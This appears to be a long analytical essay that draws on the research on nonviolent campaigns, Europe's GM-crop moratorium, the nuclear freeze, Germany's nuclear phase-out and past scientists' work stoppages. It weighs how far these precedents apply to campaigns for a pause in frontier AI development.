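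Chenoweth reported in 2020 that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90% of cases since 2010. That figure seems to cover a narrower set of campaigns, so it does not by itself show that the success rate has fallen below 34%.

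A raw success rate can fall because campaigns have become less effective or because they have taken on harder targets. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, tried to separate the two. They took every country that was not a democracy in a given year between 1900 and 2019 and estimated its chance of becoming one. In simplified form, their model is

Pr(transition) = *f*(*θ* × mobilisation + other factors).

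Mobilisation is 1 if the country had a pro-democracy campaign of at least 1,000 people that year or in the previous two years, and 0 otherwise. The other factors are income, population and how long the country had been undemocratic. The function *f* turns the total into a probability, and *θ* measures how much difference a campaign makes. Dahl and colleagues let *θ* change over time, whereas earlier researchers had usually estimated one value for the whole period.

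The researchers found a clear positive effect only from the early 1980s to about 2014, peaking just before 2000. The high success rates of the 1990s therefore look unusual, and today's campaigns may be closer to the historical norm. To test whether a few famous cases had produced the pattern, they changed some outcomes at random. They had to turn more than 20 successes into failures before the peak noticeably flattened. The later decline is less certain, since turning about ten failures after 2010 into successes would have removed much of it.

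Two of the researchers, Rudolfsen and Dahl, discuss possible causes in *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday* (2026). Changes in the size of campaigns, the mix of participants, coordination among leaders, the amount of repression and the location of protests do not match the rise and fall, although the available measures are crude. Other scholars blame movements' reliance on social media and big demonstrations without building lasting organisations. Governments may also have become better at finding and isolating key activists, while Western countries put less pressure on autocrats and autocrats help one another more. Rudolfsen and Dahl could not test these ideas conclusively. They note that their data end in 2019, before student protests forced out Bangladesh's prime minister and mass protest in South Korea helped stop its president's attempt to sideline democracy.

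Most of these explanations have little to do with an American company or Congress. Weak organisation is the exception. PauseAI's British group, for example, now has to turn the people who signed up in September's rush into members who will still be active in a year.

### What the critics dispute

Researchers can easily miss a peaceful campaign that a government crushes in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth admitted in 2008 that this could bias their data towards success, and they asked experts to help find forgotten failures. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, likens the problem to searching only where the light is good. He reproduced the original results, then used simulations to test how sensitive they were to missing campaigns.

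If the true success rate of nonviolent campaigns were 26%, the same as for violent ones, the researchers would have had to miss slightly more failed nonviolent campaigns than the total number of nonviolent campaigns they included. That seems like a lot, unless one counts every tiny group that ever tried. They will have missed violent failures too, because the list of civil wars leaves out any armed group that the army destroyed before 1,000 people died in battle. So the gap between 53% and 26% is probably more reliable than the 53% figure. That figure doesn't give a new protest group's chance of success, because it covers only campaigns that had already become large enough for historians to notice.

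Campaigns are also hard to classify because many are partly violent. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin objects that Chenoweth and Stephan ignored unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, which he thinks was pivotal in some revolutions. He also says they left out failed peaceful uprisings and successful violent ones. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since widened the dataset and corrected errors. Dahl and colleagues agree that the original classification largely separated armed conflict from everything else, and they cite Dworschak's point that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change the conclusions.

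In their own data, Dahl and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect for nonviolent campaigns alone, and no sign that violent ones led to democracy. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) adds that campaigns by excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than those by privileged groups, but still do better without violence. These findings support peaceful methods over armed ones, but they don't show whether a smashed window would help or hurt a campaign against AI. Answering that would take experiments on public support.

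People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak and take up arms only where nothing else has a chance. The invented figures below show how this could produce the whole gap in success rates even if the choice of method made no difference.

| Government | Success rate, whatever the method | Share of nonviolent campaigns | Share of violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 66% | 12% |
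| Strong | 20% | 34% | 88% |
| Overall success rate | | 53% | 26% |

Size and defections raise a similar problem. People like to join a winning side, so a campaign may grow because the ruler is about to fall, and soldiers may desert for the same reason. In their 2008 analysis, Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only at its peak, which makes it hard to tell what happened first. They acknowledged that they could therefore make only tentative claims about causes.

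Chenoweth and Stephan tried to deal with the problem by allowing for differences such as how democratic the government was. In the book they also used instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor, usually hard to find, that affects a campaign's success only by affecting whether the campaign is peaceful. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the factors the book uses are implausible and give unstable results. They also say that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some findings, and that reasonable changes to the statistical models weaken the advantage of nonviolence. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective, but stress that they have not shown nonviolence backfires.

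Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables for the book in April 2026, the same month that Crabtree and Holbein's paper is dated. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan followed with a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The dispute is unsettled. It matters to someone who wants to use 53% as a forecast, but it hardly matters to someone choosing between peaceful protest and armed revolt, since neither side claims that violence works better.

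### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI companies are not governments, and the campaigns most like AI protest are the social and economic ones that Chenoweth and Stephan left out. A pause may be easier to win than the fall of a ruler because an executive can agree to it and keep the job. But it is also easier to reverse, because a company can restart a training run much faster than a dictator who has fled the country can usually return to power. A lasting pause would also need several companies, and eventually at least two governments, to stop together, whereas each campaign in the dataset had a single main target.

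Large crowds still matter, but they have more leverage over Congress than over an AI company. A ruler needs millions of people to obey, pay taxes and go to work. An AI company needs a few thousand employees, a supply of chips and electricity, investors and paying customers, but it doesn't need the cooperation of outsiders. The evidence on whether marches change votes comes from studies of elections rather than revolutions.

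Backfire is weaker in protests against companies. Companies call the police when protesters block a door, and footage of the arrests may win some sympathy, but arrests are mild compared with soldiers firing on a crowd. Campaigners still have a reason to stay peaceful, because a violent group would frighten away the ordinary members and elite allies it needs. Varied tactics should be useful against a company too, provided each one threatens something the company needs. Stalling a building permit or getting a contract cancelled adds more pressure than another march past the same offices.

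At an AI company, the closest counterpart to a defecting official is a skilled employee. Executives can't train a frontier model by themselves, just as a dictator can't personally guard every street. Which groups withdraw cooperation seems to matter in revolutions as well. Democracy Digest's *What drives democratization?* reports that Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig studied about 150 countries and found that industrial workers had been key agents of democratisation.

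A case from occupied Norway is closer to the AI campaigns because the dispute was over a policy. According to The Forge, a magazine for organisers, the puppet leader Vidkun Quisling tried to put Nazi ideas into the school curriculum in 1942. About 83% of teachers refused, went on strike or taught underground. Quisling had teachers arrested and sent 500 to a concentration camp, but parents rallied behind them and he gave way. He could hardly run the schools without so many teachers, but he might have held out against a strike by a tenth of them.

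AI employees have not yet defected by the standard of the 2008 dataset. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was an individual act, which Stephan and Chenoweth would not have counted. The more than 1,200 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" expressed a view about policy but did not refuse any work. A researcher strike, in which employees collectively refuse to make models more capable, would come much closer to defection.

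Even then, a walkout by researchers is unlikely to quadruple a campaign's chances, as security-force defections did in the data. When soldiers refuse to fire, protesters may be able to enter the palace that same day. When researchers stop work, the existing models keep running and bringing in money, and a rival may hire the strikers. A company can also automate more of the work, and the more research its models can do, the less a walkout would disrupt it. Automation could weaken researchers' power to refuse, much as the drone army that Amodei fears would weaken soldiers' power.

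## Past campaigns against technologies and weapons

Campaigns to stop a technology are a closer guide to AI protest than campaigns to bring down a government. In Europe, opponents of genetically modified crops got most of what they wanted within about three years of winning the public's attention. American campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze never got one, but they may have helped bring about treaties that cut the number of weapons. Cases like these can't give a success rate, because many campaigns that had little effect have been forgotten. They are more useful for identifying what leverage campaigners had and considering whether AI protesters have anything similar.

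### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, often to help the plants survive weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of them in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption...*, calls this one of the fastest starts of any technology in history. Annual sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto, the American company most closely associated with the crops, was worth more than $25 billion.

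Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops began before the crops existed. From the 1980s, activists in several countries met at conferences, shared research and worked out a common case against genetic engineering. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe a small group that went on to change the course of an industry. The activists won an early vote in 1995, when the European Parliament voted 240 to 188 against a law that would have made it easier to patent living things, but the Parliament passed a modified version two years later. Few other people were paying attention. Even in France, according to Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, the debate stayed within a fairly small circle until late 1996, when the first GM imports arrived from the United States and people began to argue about an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis.

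By that time many Europeans had reasons to distrust official reassurances about food. In March 1996 the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. France had had scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the cloning of a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, recalls that press coverage went from "The World's first" to "Hitler's dream" within a day. Although none of these events involved GM food, they made it easier to believe that scientists and officials were taking risks with other people's lives.

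Bonny found that environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth began the French campaign against GM food, and that a farmers' union and opponents of globalisation later joined them. They organised petitions, lawsuits and demonstrations, and gave supporters standard letters to send to politicians and food companies. They also repeated their warnings through email lists and websites, which were then new, until even one-sided claims seemed well established. The campaign rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble. Groups like it therefore had an interest in continuing the campaign whether or not GM food was dangerous.

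Opposition rose in every EU country between 1996 and 1999, though by very different amounts. The table shows Mohorčich's survey figures alongside each government's position at the June 1999 meeting of EU environment ministers.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed to GM food, 1999 | Government's position, June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | Suspend new approvals |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | Suspend new approvals |
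| Denmark | 57% | 65% | Suspend new approvals |
| France | 46% | 65% | Suspend new approvals |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | Suspend new approvals |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
| Finland | 23% | 31% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
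| Spain | 20% | 30% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | Approve only if shown to be safe |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | Signed neither statement |
| Portugal | 28% | 45% | Signed neither statement |
| Ireland | 27% | 44% | Signed neither statement |

The five governments that wanted a suspension had, on average, the most hostile publics, but public opinion doesn't explain everything. Austrians were as hostile as Luxembourgers, yet their government signed the milder statement, and Italy was one of the five although its public was slightly less hostile than Britain's. The second survey took place in November 1999, according to Allum, Bauer and colleagues' *Biotechnology and the European public*. Some of the opposition may therefore have followed the governments' decisions instead of causing them.

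The percentages also leave out about half of the people surveyed. Gaskell counted only the "decided public", meaning people who gave one of three common combinations of answers about whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Among them, opposition across the EU rose from 39% to 53%. Among everyone surveyed, opposition rose only 4 points, from 20% to 24%, while support fell 11 points, from 32% to 21%.

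Those supporters were probably easy to lose because GM food offered shoppers little. The crops cut farmers' costs, but the food was no tastier or safer and not noticeably cheaper. Gaskell found that Europeans still favoured genetic engineering for medicines, where they could see a benefit and would tolerate some risk. AI companies have an easier case to make to people who use chatbots every day.

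### How the supermarkets gave way

In March 1998 the small British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. By the spring of 1999 nearly every big supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe had followed. Gaskell thinks they did so mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought GM food was unsafe. But people in British focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating something dangerous without being told.

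Supermarkets were a good target because they were vulnerable to customers' worries and had power over their suppliers. After two decades of mergers, each country had only a few big chains, which competed fiercely on the quality of their food, and a worried customer could shop at a rival. Each chain bought so much that its suppliers had to do what it asked, and those suppliers could already get non-GM ingredients elsewhere. The supermarkets' refusal of GM ingredients therefore spread to food processors and then to farmers, until even some farmers outside Europe stopped planting GM seed. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the structure of the industry a primary reason for the movement's success.

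Some supermarkets went further. Just Food later reported that Asda, Tesco and Marks & Spencer had promised to stop selling meat from animals raised on GM feed as soon as they could. Meanwhile, some campaigners destroyed test fields, often at night. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the loss of customers would have discouraged companies from running them anyway.

Protest also affected decisions inside companies. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that protest weakened the managers who championed biotechnology, divided their colleagues and made investment look riskier. But only some companies moved money away from German projects, because they judged uncertain investments differently.

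### Why a few governments could stop approvals

Under EU rules from 1990, a company needed approval for any genetically engineered crop, even if the finished food was much like any other. The company applied through one country, and the other governments could object or ask for more evidence. Campaigners looked for governments that were already cautious, including those of Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and put their regulators in touch with scientists who had doubts. By 1998, requests for more evidence had brought the system to a standstill. Mohorčich quotes an activist who said the companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticise.

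Between 1997 and 2000 Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg also acted on their own, banning or restricting genetically modified products that the EU had already approved. The bans lasted longer than the protests, and in June 2005 ministers rejected a plan to lift restrictions on eight products, according to Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005). Twenty-two of the EU's 25 members at the time voted to keep the bans, as Lab Online's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* reported.

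At the decisive meeting in June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have all new approvals of GM products suspended until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. Seven other governments said they would not approve any GM product until it had been shown to do no harm. Both statements are in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's European affairs committee.

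Five of the fifteen governments were enough because an approval needed 62 of the ministers' 87 votes, so 26 votes could block it. Larger countries had more votes. France and Italy had ten each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, which made 30. If either France or Italy had dropped out, the other four would have had only 20. Britain opposed the suspension and argued that its own safeguards were good enough, according to The Independent, but it could not outvote the five. The Independent also reported that 11 applications were waiting and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had approved nothing for more than a year.

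If ministers could not agree, the Commission could approve a product itself, but it did not do so for almost six years, until 2004. It probably held back because 12 of the 15 governments had publicly demanded either a halt or much more caution. BioWorld reported that ministers also refused a Commission proposal to end the halt early.

The campaigners benefited from having many governments to approach. If they failed to persuade London, they could still try Paris or Copenhagen, and winning over a few governments could hold up approvals for the whole EU. They also had elite allies. *Towards meaningful moratorium on GMO* notes that Finland and Italy had environment ministers from Green parties, and that the German Greens took over the environment, health and foreign ministries in late 1998.

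That is also why small protests were enough. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others undressed at the World Food Summit in Rome. They got plenty of press coverage, though the demonstrations of the late 1990s do not seem to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Campaigners only needed to make a few people who already had power worry. Supermarkets gave way because they feared losing customers, and ministers from a few countries could together block an approval.

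### What the victory did not settle

The European halt did not stop GM crops elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted 185 million hectares of them in 2016, more than four times the area planted in 1999. If an AI campaign likewise won a halt in only some countries, models would continue to improve in the others.

The campaigners' methods could stop a useful technology as well as a dangerous one, so their success did not show that they were right about GM foods. Most scientists who study the question consider the GM foods on the market as safe as ordinary food. The European Commission complained of "unjustified fears and prejudice" and warned that they were driving biotechnology companies out of the EU, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. Poor countries that sold food to Europe also had to worry about losing that market if they planted GM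 crops. Defenders of the halt reply that nobody had yet ruled out long-term harm and that people should be able to choose what they eat.

### The same campaign in America

American campaigners made many of the same arguments and mostly failed. *Targeting capital*, by Schurman and Munro, found that the British movement effectively closed the country's market to GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact. By 2006 GM varieties made up almost 90% of the soya and 60% of the maize grown in the United States.

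Conditions in the United States were different. In 1995 as many as 73% of Americans supported genetic engineering in food. US regulators judged the finished product rather than how it was made, so GM crops did not automatically need special approval. Federal agencies made the decisions, so no group of sympathetic states could delay them. Supermarkets also had less power over the companies that processed and traded the crops.

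"Negligible" is a little harsh, however. Mohorčich points out that American activists helped keep a GM potato and a GM wheat off the market. In 1999 Heinz, Gerber and Frito-Lay dropped GM ingredients because they feared a backlash. As in Europe, the pressure worked on companies with brands to protect. It had little effect on soya and maize used in animal feed or as inconspicuous ingredients in processed food. By the same logic, an AI boycott would probably affect a well-known chatbot more than a model that a bank or an army uses out of public view.

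### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for protest during an arms race is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. A freeze was easy to understand, while few voters could follow the complicated limits on particular types of missile that earlier arms talks had produced. Supporters could also answer critics who called it surrender, because neither country would have to stop unless the other did. Stop the AI Race makes its proposed pause conditional for the same reason.

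A nuclear freeze would have been easier to check than a pause in AI training, because satellites could photograph missile silos and instruments could detect the shock from most underground tests. Hidden production was harder to detect, and opponents doubted that the Soviet government would allow enough inspections. They also argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, especially in land-based missiles.

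The nuclear freeze campaign started locally. In November 1980, on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts backed a freeze. Town meetings across Vermont did the same in March 1982. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, perhaps a million people demonstrated in the streets of New York and in Central Park. It was probably the largest political demonstration in American history up to then, though only about 0.4% of the population took part. That autumn ten states held referendums on the freeze, and voters in nine approved it.

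Congress was slower to support a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the resolution was not binding. Members had also added a clause that would end the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set time. Supporting the freeze did not stop the House from voting later that month to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

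Reagan moved towards nuclear arms control, but unevenly. In April 1982 he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." That October he claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the campaign. A year later he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A treaty to reduce long-range weapons followed in 1991, under his successor.

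Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Lawrence Wittner gives it much of the credit. He argues that officials who had shown little interest in arms control began to offer talks, and to speak less casually about nuclear war, because they were losing public support. Reagan's remark to Shultz fits this account, since he linked meeting Andropov to the pressure for arms control. So does the timing of his May 1982 proposal for talks on long-range weapons, which came when the freeze campaign was spreading quickly.

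Paul Lettow puts more weight on Reagan's own beliefs. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and saw his military build-up as a way to make the Soviet government negotiate. Beth Fischer thinks the turning point came in late 1983, before Gorbachev took power. That November, some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for an attack, and Reagan was alarmed to hear how frightened they had been. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who accepted terms and inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

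Protest seems to have made arms control politically useful to a president who already wanted to reduce nuclear weapons, though he could achieve little until the Soviet Union had a leader who would make a deal. Larger claims for the movement are hard to defend. The United States put new missiles into western Europe in late 1983 despite enormous protests there. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. The campaign had faded by 1987, when the first treaty was signed.

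American campaigners had hardly any leverage over the Soviet government. Soviet citizens who set up independent peace groups risked arrest, and the official peace groups supported government policy. Campaigners who want the United States and China to stop AI development together face a similar problem, because a march in San Francisco puts no direct pressure on the Chinese government. They can try to make their own government more willing to negotiate and hope that China's leaders have their own reasons to agree.

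The treaties also differed from what the movement had asked for. They removed some weapons but did not freeze production or testing, and the United States continued to test until 1992. A campaign for an AI pause might likewise end with inspections or limits on certain systems while training continued. Campaigners would have to decide whether to accept that as progress or treat it as a way of avoiding their demand.

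### German nuclear power and solar geoengineering

Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, about half a century after local people began to protest against them. The Green party grew partly out of those protests. It entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats, and the two parties agreed to phase out nuclear power. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Huge crowds protested in Germany, the Greens threatened to win important state elections, and Merkel brought back the phase-out.

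France kept its reactors after Fukushima, so the disaster alone does not explain Germany's decision to close its own. The German protesters had a party in parliament and a phase-out plan that an earlier government had adopted, and the country had other sources of electricity to replace the reactors. Critics argue that Germany could have burned less coal by closing its coal plants before its reactors. The power companies also fought back, and Vattenfall sought €4.7 billion in compensation.

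Protesters have found it easier to stop an experiment before an industry has grown up around it. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for solar geoengineering, which would cool the earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. The flight would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, and several environmental groups wrote to ask the researchers to cancel it. They warned that the technology carried catastrophic risks and could weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

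A British project called SPICE is a less clear case. Its researchers planned to pump water through a hose hanging from a balloon, to test whether the method could one day deliver particles. They postponed the test in September 2011, partly because they expected opposition. More than 50 groups eventually signed a letter against it, and the researchers cancelled it in 2012. But protest may have made little difference, since the lead scientist, Matthew Watson, said the reason for cancelling was a conflict of interest created when some of the engineers applied for a related patent.

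Neither experiment was a source of large profits, and a university could stop without worrying about losing customers to a competitor. AI might have been easier to slow in the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading research, but few people outside the field saw a reason to try.

### How AI compares

| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear freeze | German nuclear power | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
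|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits at stake | Billions of dollars in seed sales | Arms contracts | About €73 billion from longer plant lives | Almost none | Company values in the trillions of dollars |
| Rivalry between states | Trade disputes with the United States | The Cold War | Little, apart from energy security | Little | Intense, mainly between the United States and China |
| Visible harm | None from GM food, but fresh food scandals | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Chernobyl and Fukushima | None | Break-ins by AI agents, but no mass disaster |
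| Benefit to consumers | Very small | None direct, though supporters claimed that the weapons kept the peace | Electricity, which other plants could supply | None yet | Large for people who use AI every day |
| Elite allies | Green ministers and cautious regulators | The House, but not the Senate | The Greens, and later Merkel | Members of an advisory committee | A minority in Congress |
| Veto points | Many, and a few governments together could stop a product | The Senate and the president, who could block a freeze | State elections that threatened the government | One university | Many, but most can also block a pause |

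A veto point is a place in the political system where someone can block a decision, which helps whoever prefers the outcome without one. Companies needed approval to sell a new GM crop in the EU, so five ministers could keep Monsanto's new crops off the market in 1999 by creating a deadlock. American AI companies today need no general permission to train a model, so training continues if the Senate or the president blocks a bill to restrict it.

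Campaigners could reverse this by winning a law that required approval before training, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. Any later delay would then help them, which gives companies a strong reason to fight such a law. Data centres are already closer to the European case, because a company needs permits and electricity before it can run one. A town or state that refuses may stop that building, though the company can look for another site.

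The other rows give campaigners mixed reasons for hope. They have more allies in Congress than when the pause letter appeared in 2023, and the break-ins of July 2026 gave people something concrete to fear. But millions of people now rely on AI, and a campaign that seemed to threaten the tools they use would face resistance that opponents of GM food never met. Campaigners may need to explain often that a pause on training new models would leave those tools running.

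### Does a technology like AI always spread?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that nobody can hold AI back for long. He considers it a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is used throughout the economy and leads to further inventions. He writes that for such technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press, Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, and imperial China turned away British manufactures, yet all three eventually adopted what they had refused. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they have spread to few countries, but they are extremely hard to build, and the world has still come close to nuclear war.

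Part of this pattern comes from how people choose the examples. Nobody calls a technology general-purpose until it has spread through much of the economy, so a list of such technologies can hardly include one that people stopped. A fairer comparison would use technologies that resembled AI in who built them, what the builders stood to gain and why others objected. Individual inventors and small workshops developed many of the older technologies, and others could copy them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they depend on chips from a supply chain that few companies control, which gives governments more points at which to intervene than they had with the printing press.

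Suleyman's examples also show that a technology can be delayed for a long time even if it eventually spreads. The Ottomans had no Turkish-language press until 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. The delay may have badly harmed the empire, so it is a poor argument for refusing new technology. But many AI campaigners want a pause to make AI safe rather than a permanent ban. If Amodei is right that one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the danger, even a short delay would be very valuable.

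Companies benefit from calling their products inevitable, because people seldom fight what they think they cannot stop. In the late 1990s a Monsanto spokeswoman told British campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not", according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*. About a year later the EU had halted new approvals of genetically modified crops. But she was largely right about most of the other big farming countries.

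Sceptics object that the comparison misleads campaigners because AI is worth so much more than these other technologies. At its peak in the 1990s, Monsanto was worth about $47 billion in today's money, while Anthropic was reportedly worth $1.7 trillion at its stock-market debut, roughly 36 times as much. A supermarket that dropped GM ingredients could buy others at little extra cost, but the only similar substitutes for a frontier model are a rival's model or an older one. Investors have also accepted years of losses in the hope of much larger profits later, so a drop in this year's sales might not change a company's plans.

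The difference in strategic stakes may matter even more. European governments gave up little security by refusing GM maize, whereas American and Chinese officials fear that falling behind in AI could make them lose a war. Governments do sometimes forgo powerful weapons. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and abandoned its programme in 1968, after public opinion had turned against it and the governing party risked splitting over it. But Swedish leaders had also concluded that a small arsenal would be expensive and might draw the country into a war, and they were not giving up a lead over a rival, as the United States would be if it restricted AI.

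Even scholars of the GM campaign are cautious about whether its success could be repeated. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the halt to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it a rare achievement in EU policymaking. AI campaigners have no equivalent of the European approval system, and they face companies with far more money. These differences are a greater obstacle to a permanent ban in one country than to a short pause that all the leading companies join, including the Chinese ones.

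## What scientists and technology workers have won by refusing to work

Scientists and engineers can refuse to build a technology, much as supermarkets refused to buy GM ingredients. Since 1969 they have stopped work, or threatened to, over weapons, dangerous biology, censorship and the firing of a chief executive. Some won a concession within days or months, usually when a single employer could grant it without giving up much. They have seldom stopped the work for long, because another organisation took it over or the employer later reversed its decision.

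### One day at MIT

In November 1968 three physics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discussed how to oppose the military use of science. Their idea became a research stoppage on 4 March 1969, which groups at at least 40 universities and colleges joined, according to Physics Today's *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals*. Several thousand people at MIT went to hear speeches, but the university's public relations office said research seemed to be continuing at close to its normal level.

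The organisers had already softened the protest. Fifty senior professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, had signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), which called the misuse of science a major threat to mankind. But faculty support fell when newspapers began to write about a "research strike". According to Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, the professors got the university to endorse a day of reflection as a compromise, and students could strike if they wanted to.

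Eighteen other professors objected even to that. In their *Public Statement* (1969), Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that nobody can turn research on and off "like a faucet", because it takes years or decades. They meant this as a defence of research, but it also explains why the stoppage had so little leverage, since a scientist who loses one day in March can make it up by April.

In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. The stoppage alone does not seem to have caused this, since Bunk says the administration began to consider the move seriously only after students tried to storm the building. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reports that in November 1969, 375 protesters blocked an entrance for three hours until police dispersed them. MIT kept its other big military laboratory,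 Lincoln. The two labs had accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *Universities*.

The weapons research continued under a new owner. About ten years later, Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* found that the laboratory, now separate from MIT, was still working on Trident and cruise missiles. A third of its directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. The more lasting result of March 1969 was probably the Union of Concerned Scientists, which still campaigns.

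### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to say he feared this could spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz dropped the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

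Three years later Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in July 1974. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

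The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work could continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules.

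These scientists delayed their own experiments for a few months and expected to resume them. They were not fighting an employer. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg writes that they had a stake in advancing the science and in not leaving the rules to others. He doubts the same approach would work where economic self-interest is strong.

Commerce was already straining the system in the 1970s. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi adds that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

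The danger turned out to be much smaller than feared. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that by 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and that most of the work was no longer regulated. Little was lost because the moratorium was short, though its opponents could say that it had held up harmless research.

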